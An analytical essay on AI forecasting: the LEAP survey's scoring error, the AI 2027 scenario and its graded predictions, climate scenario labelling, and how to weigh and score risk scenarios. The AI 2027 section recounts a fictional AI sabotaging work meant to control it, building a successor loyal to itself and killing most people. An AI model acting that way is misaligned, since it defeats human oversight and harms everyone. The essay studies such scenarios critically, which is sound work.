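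In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a song as good as a major record label's releases, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher, though slowly. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and taxis can drive themselves anywhere. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days, weeks or months.

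Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress. The survey had no option for near-stagnation or for rejecting all three scenarios. Experts may take the range of options as a guide to what is reasonable. Someone who expects very little progress might then treat the slow scenario as the cautious forecast and the moderate one as the sensible middle.

One of the panel's researchers replied that the question asked which scenario would be the *best match*, so a future with even less progress would still count as slow. Other questions in the survey let experts forecast very little change. The researcher added that some panellists, unlike Bouchard, thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard answered that neither the "best match" wording nor expertise prevents anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay near a starting point in the question.

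The reply shows that the answers were logically complete, but not that the descriptions had no influence. To test for that influence, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel different scenarios, perhaps with a stagnant future as the slowest. The researcher said that LEAP was running tests of framing. On software, at least, the slow scenario looks less ambitious now than it did to Bouchard, though its household robots may take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours 80% of the time.

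The other dispute was about what the answers meant. The survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The report originally presented the average expert's answers, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, as the chances that the world would most closely match those scenarios. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of becoming president.

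The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), worked out the difference. The best forecast of the share depends on how well the panel will recognise rapid progress:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* is the share who would choose it if it didn't. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects these shares to be 85% and 15%. The expected share is 8.5% plus 13.5%, or 22%. This expert could therefore give almost the same answer that the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. With the same expected shares, an expert who believes the chance is 23% should answer 31%.

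The share and the probability are sure to match only if every panellist gets it right, meaning *a* is 100% and *b* is zero. The expert's answer should also depend on the scoring rule. If the score uses squared errors, as titotal found it did, an average is best. If it used absolute errors, the expert in the example should answer 15%, the most likely result.

It seems unlikely that many people did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. Most respondents probably gave their own probability for each scenario. If so, the original report was right by accident. At least one participating superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the published shares can't be converted back into probabilities.

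Ezra Karger, one of the report's researchers, defended the institute's design, arguing that asking about the panel separates a forecaster's own stubborn opinions from what other experts will conclude. It also gives the institute something to score in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. Titotal agreed that the questions need to be scorable, but replied that a single number doesn't show whether an expert expects rapid progress or expects the panel to be wrong.

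The institute nevertheless corrected the report by early December 2025. The report now reads that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario, and the institute made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Karger maintained that the mistake had no large effect on the report's findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but noted that the affected question came closest to what readers most wanted to know.

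Later surveys by the institute asked for or reported probabilities. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave the rapid scenario an average of 14%, well below the panel's 23%. Titotal's argument would lead us to expect a gap in this direction if many panellists had answered the question as written, but the surveys also covered different people at different times. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% probability that more than half of the panel's members would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. This figure is a probability, but it combines the chance that such AI will exist with the chance that the panel will recognise it.

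## AI 2027: its influence, its critics and its record

Nobody can check the Citrini essay's ending until 2028, but many of the dates in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and far more detailed scenario, have already passed. Published on 3 April 2025, it describes how AI systems come to surpass people at every mental task by the end of 2027, and what might happen to people afterwards. Its authors included many specific numbers so that anyone could later see who had been right, and they have since graded their own predictions.

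### The story and its date

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, left OpenAI in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The other main authors were Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who has an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

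The story begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants that can order a burrito. A fictional company, OpenBrain, focuses on building AI that is good at AI research, so that each model helps build the next. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In early 2027 AI is close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals its best model. Research then speeds up until AI is far better than the best humans at everything. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging work meant to keep it under control. Someone leaks this to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

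Here the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the AI builds a successor that shares its goals instead of its makers'. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills almost all of them with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company successfully switches to a safer design. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that this ending depends on luck. He and his co-authors had tried to write a happy ending that didn't rely on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but had trouble making one realistic.

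The authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a crisis might develop, and took comments from more than 100 people. They also published separate forecasts of computing power, AI's goals and the speed of progress. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, came late and served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. The story therefore didn't simply follow from the forecasts, and moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

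The date had therefore partly been set in early 2024, when the writing began and 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. The authors defended 2027 as their mode, the single most likely year, which is a much weaker claim than it sounds. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 15% chance, 2028 14%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, and spreads the rest over later years. Their mode is 2027, but their median is 2030 and they are 85% sure AGI won't arrive in 2027.

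### Why they wrote one story

Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for writing a scenario. People often said that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through how it could happen. A concrete scenario gives critics something to disagree with and helps those who agree decide what to work on. It also makes the danger feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument does, and people are more likely to read it to the end.

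The last of these reasons fits the research on vividness. The reason about feeling real is more worrying, because a story can feel real without being likely.

Lifland also described a problem for anyone writing a detailed scenario. If there is a 3% chance of some extraordinary event each month, the most likely outcome in any single month is that none happens, so an author who always writes the most likely next step will produce a story without any. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is 63%. The authors tried to include some surprises for this reason, and Lifland thinks they should have included more, although each one gives critics an improbable detail to attack.

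### Attention and belief

Newspapers covered AI 2027 in its first week, and by 15 April the legal site Lawfare had interviewed two of the scenario's authors, in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). In May US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. In July 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released a dramatised video of it that drew millions of views. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what the authors had expected.

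None of this measures belief. When Douthat asked Vance about pausing AI development, Vance worried that China wouldn't pause, a concern American officials had raised long before AI 2027. People can also watch the whole video and come away less convinced. One forum commenter showed it to friends, who dismissed it as more AI hype.

Lifland thinks many readers' views moved in the right direction, towards taking fast progress seriously. He may well be right, but an author mostly hears from readers who cared enough to get in touch. Checking this would require forecasts that readers made before they saw the scenario. The LEAP panel can't provide them because it started after AI 2027 appeared.

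The timing also makes the scenario's influence hard to isolate. Two weeks before the scenario came out, METR published its measurements of "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR found that it was doubling every few months, so anyone who began to expect AGI sooner that spring could have been responding to METR's data. Lifland's own median moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 in the year before the scenario came out, and Lifland attributes the change to work on the timelines forecast, which drew on METR's trend.

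### A curve with little data behind it

The most thorough criticism concerned the model behind the date. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist and blogger, examined the model's code and assumptions. The model extended METR's trend to estimate when AI would be able to do all of a company's coding. It gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and 10% to slower growth. Much of the criticism concerned the superexponential curve.

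On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. If each doubling is shorter than the last by the same percentage, the times for all the future doublings add up to a finite total:

time until the horizon is infinite = time for the next doubling ÷ fraction by which each doubling shortens

The table shows what happens if the next doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling shorter by | Time for the next four doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
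|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8 months | 40 months |
| 5% | 14.8 months | 80 months |
| 2% | 15.5 months | 200 months |
| 0% | 16 months | Never |

After more than a year of data, the curves are barely two months apart, and METR's measurements are too noisy to separate them reliably. Yet one curve reaches infinity in just over three years and another in nearly 17. The formula doesn't include today's time horizon, so with these settings an AI that can manage one-minute tasks reaches an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that can manage one-hour tasks.

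Lifland argues for such a curve because he expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length. There will then be no length at which it fails half the time, so its horizon will be infinite, which ordinary exponential growth can never reach. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must bend at some point, but it doesn't establish whether that happens in 2027 or 2053. Lifland told AXRP that his belief in such a curve hardly depends on past data, and called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's biggest limitations.

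The authors accepted some of titotal's specific points and changed the model, but rejected the broader charge that such modelling isn't worth much. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, also defends using imperfect models, though its author had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying the code.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

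### Overconfidence and the least likely step

Others complained that the title and the precise detail made the authors seem surer than they were. Lifland agreed that the title had led many people to focus on the year, more than the authors had expected. In November 2025 they added a note near the top of the website saying that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians were later. The scenario had been out for seven months by then, and anyone who knew it only from the video or a headline was unlikely to see the note.

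The authors wrote two endings partly to prevent this impression, because they worried that a single ending would look like a confident prediction. They also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a discussion of titotal's critique, a contributor to AI 2027 defended the scenario as an attempt to be compelling only "if indeed its claims are true". This is a good standard, because a text that would be less convincing if its claims were false has a high likelihood ratio. AI 2027's footnotes, data and dated predictions partly meet the standard because a sceptic can check them. Alexander's rewriting doesn't, because a good writer can make a false story just as engaging.

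A third objection is that a smooth story makes its least likely step hard to notice. AI 2027 gives the size of a data centre and the goals of a superhuman AI in the same confident tone. Yet Lifland recalled that the authors gave the particular goals they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The reply is that every possible future contains improbable details, and that many other goals would have led to the same outcome. This reply works for the goals, but less well for human extinction, the story's most memorable event. Lifland thinks an AI that had taken control would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Many of the authors put that probability close to 50% when they wrote the story.

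### How the authors changed their minds

The authors have kept publishing new forecasts for several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for all of AI research. The table shows the main revisions, taken from AXRP, the August update and two other updates, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

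| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | AGI: about 2031 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029; AGI: 2030 | Automated coder: 2032; AGI: 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman researcher: 50% before 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman researcher: likely in 2027 |

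The forecasts moved away from 2027 and then came back. The last and largest change was mainly due to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues therefore put progress at about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). They calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027.

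They had not expected it. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the fastest, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

The new estimate is also shaky. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge it. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report.

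In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting, but also thought that many of them were only now changing their views in a way that evidence had justified months earlier. Both complaints can be correct, because someone who ignores a series of moderate signals and then reacts to one dramatic report may overcorrect.

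### How the predictions have scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded their scenario in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which AI 2027 places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

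AI 2027 made some good predictions and some poor ones. It put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025, and the real figure was about $20 billion. It predicted that scores on a standard programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most about two months. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, though they admitted that some were already true at publication.

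The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors, to their credit, preferred to average by category, which lowered their score. The result for time horizons also depends on which forecast counts as the prediction. Progress was at 104% of the pace on a central path from their original model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had shared, which contained an error.

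By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The authors counted the section "China Wakes Up" as a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort as it does in the story. The public also cared less about AI than the authors had predicted, at least in the survey they had chosen to measure this.

The speedup that AI gives to AI research is the measure that matters most to the plot. In August it was far behind the others, but three months later the authors put it five months ahead of schedule. Real progress can't plausibly have changed that much so quickly. Mostly the evidence changed, so the scenario's key variable is also among the hardest to score.

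An independent check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that essentially everything the scenario had placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. It described progress as only about a month behind, but that is a large delay for a scenario that had covered only five months by the end of August. Five months of predicted progress took six, a pace of about 83%, which is close to the scenario authors' own later figure.

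In November 2026 METR updated its time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026). Even so, time horizons seem to be well behind AI 2027. In a central version of the scenario's model, AI would by the end of 2026 succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three working weeks, or about 120 hours. In October the writer Todd (2026) said in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that an earlier personal forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. Going from 6 hours to 120 takes more than four doublings, or well over a year if each takes four months, as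 in METR's original plot. But AI 2027 describes a company's internal models, which are usually ahead of public ones.

METR also tested work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI 2027 predicts that by January 2027, OpenBrain's model will already be as good at deciding what to study next as a below-average scientist at the company. That prediction is almost due, as are some that are easier to check, such as a 30% rise in the stock market during 2026 and a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington.

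### Did most people expect too little?

Most other forecasts of AI progress were too slow, even if AI 2027 was somewhat too fast. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better. Only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly.

Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic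 had about $65 billion.

Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, but his ranking relies on the authors' own estimate of 70–90%, so it isn't independent confirmation. He also co-founded 80,000 Hours, which made the video.

The underestimate wasn't universal either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey about 2025 alone and found the median forecasts mostly close. Respondents underestimated revenue by a factor of about two but overestimated the best score on the programming test, which was 81% rather than the 88% they expected. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected that AI would have had no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

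In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But METR had few tasks that long, so the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours.

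### Whether the story helped

Todd's evidence suggests a defence of vivid scenarios. If most people expected too little from AI, a story that raised their expectations moved them closer to the truth, however it persuaded them.

How far readers moved matters, though. Suppose that in April 2025 a reader expected progress at half the pace of AI 2027, and that the true pace was 75% of the scenario's. A reader who came away completely convinced would still be off by 25 points, but would now expect progress to be too fast instead of too slow. Moving halfway would have removed the error. If the true pace was 90%, becoming completely convinced would have reduced the error from 40 points to 10.

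A good outcome also can't show that the reader gave the story the right weight, because that depends on what they knew when they read it. Suppose ten vivid scenarios about different subjects each deserve a probability of 20%, and a reader is so impressed that they give each one 80%. If two come true, the reader will look wise about those two, even though they overrated all ten. The same reader would presumably have believed the Citrini essay as well.

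AI 2027's many correct predictions are closer to a few independent observations than to 15, because revenue, computing power and test scores tend to rise together when investors are putting money into AI. Someone who fixed on 2027 after reading the scenario and never looked at the subject again would today hold almost the same view as its authors, but would have missed all the evidence that moved the authors away from that date and then back to it.

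Todd's explanation of the underestimate also gives stories a smaller role than the defence requires. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so forecasters made predictions between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also not realised that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A chart could have corrected both mistakes. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected them and was forecasting more accurately.

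The better case for AI 2027 is that it described a mechanism many readers hadn't thought through, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Learning about that loop gave readers a good reason to expect faster progress, even without any new facts. METR's report suggests that the loop has begun to operate at one company, though its strength is still uncertain. Readers could have learned about the loop from the technical appendix, but far fewer people would have read it.

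### From capabilities to takeover

Even a perfect record on capabilities would be little evidence of whether AI will take over. AI 2027's race ending, in which people die, and its slowdown ending, in which they survive, share everything up to the committee's vote in 2027. If every prediction before the vote came true, the likelihood ratio between the two endings would be 1.

Suppose a reader gives very fast progress a 20% chance, and takeover a 10% chance if progress is that fast. The probability of takeover by that path is then 2%. If good scores persuade the reader that fast progress is 60% likely, the probability rises to 6%. The reader is right to worry three times as much, but higher revenue or test scores give no reason to change the 10%. In the long arguments between sceptics and concerned experts, most of the disagreement was about how likely takeover would be if progress were that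 fast.

AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows", because it mostly extends existing trends. The later part depends on what goals AI systems develop, whether their makers notice, and what governments and companies do about it. The section on China is the closest thing to an early test of the politics, and the authors marked it as a miss. In the race ending, fear of China is a large part of why OpenBrain doesn't slow down. Competition between American companies could create the same pressure, since the leading ones are much closer together than in the story. A firm with a lead of two months or less has even less time to spare for safety than OpenBrain had.

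## How to write, label and score AI risk scenarios

AI 2027 has footnotes, dated predictions and a second ending, but many readers still took the year in its title for a forecast. We don't know whether a better layout would have helped, because nobody seems to have tested a full set of writing and labelling practices on an AI scenario. Researchers have tested some of the obvious remedies on other kinds of text, and not all of them worked.

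| Practice | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mark which claims are invented | Readers who pressed a key at each error they noticed in a story repeated few of those errors later | Tested, but the readers did the marking |
| Disclose financial interests | Investors who knew what their adviser stood to gain were no more accurate on average | Tested, no benefit found |
| Tell a rival outcome in equal detail | Several scenarios made transport planners favour flexible investments, but a contrasting pair made product forecasters less accurate | Tested, mixed results |
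| Give each step a probability | People lowered their estimate of an outcome after seeing the probabilities of separate pathways to it | Inferred, could backfire |
| Say what is new | Finance professionals rated recombined old news as newer than reprints | Inferred |
| Repeat the probability wherever the story appears | Statistics lost 73% of their effect in a day, and stories 32% | Inferred |
| Write down an estimate before reading | No experiment isolates this | Inferred |

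### Writing the story

Citrini's memo mixed facts, assumptions and inventions in the same confident prose. ServiceNow does charge by the number of users, but Citrini assumed that its customers would cut 15% of their staff and made up the Bloomberg headlines. An author can easily separate the three by citing a source for each fact, listing the assumptions, and setting invented material in a different typeface.

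The ending usually depends on only a few of the assumptions. The author should list these in order, each with its probability given the ones before, and put the overall probability beside them so that readers don't mistake the individual low figures for the answer. The list also shows which step is weakest. For example, readers of AI 2027's race ending couldn't have guessed that Lifland doubted its last step, in which the AI kills almost everyone.

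A rival outcome needs its own dates, actors and reasons. It should be what the author thinks most likely if the story is wrong, not a utopia. US bank regulators publish a baseline and a severe scenario every year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's baseline follows a survey of private forecasters, and its severe scenario covers the same 28 variables (RegReport, *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26*, 2026). In the baseline, unemployment rises to 4.6% and then eases to 4.2% (*Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test (DFAST) Baseline and Severely Adverse Scenarios*, 2026). Anyone who sees that next to the severe scenario's peak of 10% can tell which path the regulators expect. Writing a second path takes extra work, and an essayist may find that few people read the less dramatic one.

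Writers should state near the top of a scenario what is new in it. Citrini could have written that its scenario contained no new facts and one new argument, which is that nothing stops a slump caused by ever-cheaper AI.

Disclosing financial interests didn't help the investors in Barron and Fries' study, perhaps because people who know that an adviser is biased still can't tell by how much. Disclosure is still worth a sentence, because readers who learn that an author has bet against DoorDash know another reason the essay might have been written even if no crisis is coming.

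### Climate scientists and the missing probability

It is harder to decide whether to attach a probability to the whole story, and climate scientists have argued about this for 25 years. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and called them "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001. As the IPCC later summarized the debate, Schneider's side argued that experts should supply the probabilities, because decision-makers would otherwise make up their own without any of the techniques that control for bias. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, answered that scientists should study all possible outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

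Within weeks, fellow scientists proved Schneider right. Wigley and Raper (2001) needed probabilities to estimate future warming, found none in the IPCC's report, and treated all 35 scenarios they used as equally likely. Equal weighting makes the forecast depend on how many scenarios of each kind the modellers happened to write, so it isn't neutral. Adding ten more coal-heavy scenarios would have raised the estimated probability of a hot future, even if nothing in the world had changed.

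There is a good argument against starting with probabilities. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how probable its inputs are, or how to value the results. Experts' probabilities may then describe the world badly, and officials will tend to believe whichever expert's figures suit their politics. All of this applies to AI takeover. Lempert and colleagues would instead test a policy against many scenarios, look for the ones in which it fails, and only then ask how probable those failures would have to be to justify a different policy.

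A later dispute was over a label that made a scenario sound more likely than it was. Even Schneider, in *The worst-case scenario*, had called the most fossil-heavy of the IPCC's scenarios "business as usual", and others went on to use the phrase for its successor, RCP8.5, which modellers published in 2011. In RCP8.5, coal use rises fivefold by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario was at about the 90th percentile of those without climate policy. They blame the mislabelling partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

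Some colleagues disagreed. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, objected that people usually cited 3–5°C of warming for business as usual, not only 3°C. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, called RCP8.5 "neither problematic nor misleading" in their subtitle. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but found the change "not very substantive".

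The label made expected warming look higher than it was, and it makes progress look greater than it has been. The world has cut expected warming by 1.7°C if measured from RCP8.5, but by only about 0.7°C if measured from the middle of the no-policy range. When *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) dropped such high emissions as implausible, President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". The charge was easy to make because many people had called RCP8.5 a projection of what would happen, though it never was one. According to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new top scenario.

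Trump had already used RCP8.5 as a bad example in his 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order sensibly requires federal staff to be "transparent about the likelihood of the assumptions and scenarios used".

A more careful label could have avoided most of this without settling the 2001 argument. Both sides could have accepted "higher emissions than about nine in ten published scenarios without climate policy", because it describes the literature. It isn't a probability, since modellers don't write scenarios at random, but readers would be unlikely to mistake it for business as usual. An author of an AI scenario could likewise say that its key date is earlier than the dates forecast by 80% of a panel.

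Climate scientists also give probabilities for what follows from a scenario, even when they give none for the scenario itself. Under the new medium path, Hausfather and colleagues report median warming of 2.8°C by 2100, with 90% of model runs between 2.1°C and 3.7°C. Similarly, an author who won't estimate the probability of very fast AI progress can still estimate the probability of a slump if that progress happens.

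### Labels that survive a screenshot

Central banks have long published disaster scenarios that they don't expect to happen. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes its recession as "not a set of events that is expected, or likely, to materialise". The summary and the main text both include this statement. Both also explain that the test is meant to find out whether banks could withstand a range of shocks, and distinguish it from the scenarios that the Bank's interest-rate committee may use to illustrate uncertainty around its forecasts. The Federal Reserve put its own disclaimer in the sentence just before the 10% unemployment figure.

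Neither central bank gives a probability, and the Bank of England's "severe but plausible" could mean 1% or 10%. The Bank's summary chart shows British unemployment at 8.5% and house prices down 28%, without stating in the title or notes that these aren't forecasts. The omission hardly matters for bankers, who know what a stress test is, but someone who sees a chart of AI layoffs on social media doesn't have that background.

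A usable label can be two lines long, such as "This scenario was written in December 2026 to test trading rules, not as a forecast. The author gives a crash like this about a 1% chance in 2027." The label should appear inside the chart image, because a screenshot cuts off the caption, and next to any number that people are likely to quote. The date matters because authors change their minds, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did twice in 20 months. An author can test the label in an afternoon by showing a few strangers the chart most likely to be shared, cropped as people would crop it, and asking what probability they think the author gives the scenario.

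### Reading a scenario step by step

In April 2026 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it was running scenario analysis and simulations on AI, and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Suppose someone publishes a scenario on that subject in December 2026. In it, a forged announcement one morning in 2027 says that a large bank can't pay its debts. AI trading agents at many firms read it and sell, other agents take the falling prices as confirmation, and the S&P 500 closes down 9%.

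Before reading past the title, the reader picks a question that will have a clear answer and writes down an estimate. For example, the question might be whether the S&P 500 will close at least 7% below the previous day's close on at least one day in 2027. This happened in three of the years from 1950 to 2025 (1987, 2008 and 2020). That is about 4% of all those years and 7.5% of the last 40, and the reader settles on 6%.

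After reading, the reader sums up the new argument in one sentence: agents built on the same few models will make the same mistake at the same moment, so their errors won't cancel out. Part of this argument is old, since programs that sold automatically as prices fell worsened the 1987 crash, which the 6% already includes. The new part is that the agents could all act on the same lie.

The reader also learns from the scenario that all three language models in Wang and Saxena's test sold every time they saw a version of the fake Emulex press release. The reader had given a 20% chance to a false report fooling agents at several large firms at once during 2027. The reader thinks this test result had an 80% chance of occurring if such an episode is coming, and a 40% chance even if it isn't, because firms may add a confirmation check that the test left out. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds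 go from 1:4 to 1:2 and the probability from 20% to 33%.

Two more steps have to follow. If the agents are fooled, the reader gives a 10% chance that their selling takes the index down 7% during the day, since many funds don't let agents trade unsupervised and US exchanges pause trading after a fall of that size. If their selling does that, the chance that the index is still down 7% at the close is 30%, because false news tends to lose most of its effect within hours, as it did with United Airlines.

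probability of the new path = 33% × 10% × 30% = 1%

The new path adds to the estimate only if no crash happens for another reason, which has a 94% chance. The total therefore rises from 6% to 6.9%. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would produce the same change. A reader who finishes the story thinking the chance is about 20% would need a ratio of almost 4, or a new path 15 times as likely, and should be able to say which step justifies the increase.

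The probabilities of the possible outcomes must add up to 100%. Here the outcomes are no crash (93%), a crash caused by agents and false news (1%) and a crash for any other reason (6%). A reader who estimates these by intuition might write 90%, 5% and 10%, which add up to 105%. It is better to look for the mistake than to divide every number by 1.05, because the error is probably in the outcome the reader has just spent half an hour picturing.

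Finally, the reader turns the steps into questions, starting with whichever could change the total most. Even certainty that agents will fall for a false report would raise the new path's probability only to 3%. The second step could change it more. If a regulator reported by mid-2027 that agents acting without human approval made a quarter of all US share trades, the reader might raise that step from 10% to 50%, which would raise the new path to 5% and the total to about 11%. Writing this down before any such report comes out makes the report harder to explain away. Many AI risk scenarios offer no question as good as this one. In the long arguments about AI risk, even one of the best questions found would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average.

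### Scoring

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. The table shows the scores for the 7% fall in the S&P 500. The last column shows each forecast's average score over many such questions if the true chance were 7%.

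| Forecast | Score without a crash | Score with a crash | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0036 | 0.8836 | 0.0652 |
| 7% | 0.0049 | 0.8649 | 0.0651 |
| 20% | 0.0400 | 0.6400 | 0.0820 |

If *p* is the forecast and *q* is the true chance, the long-run average is:

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

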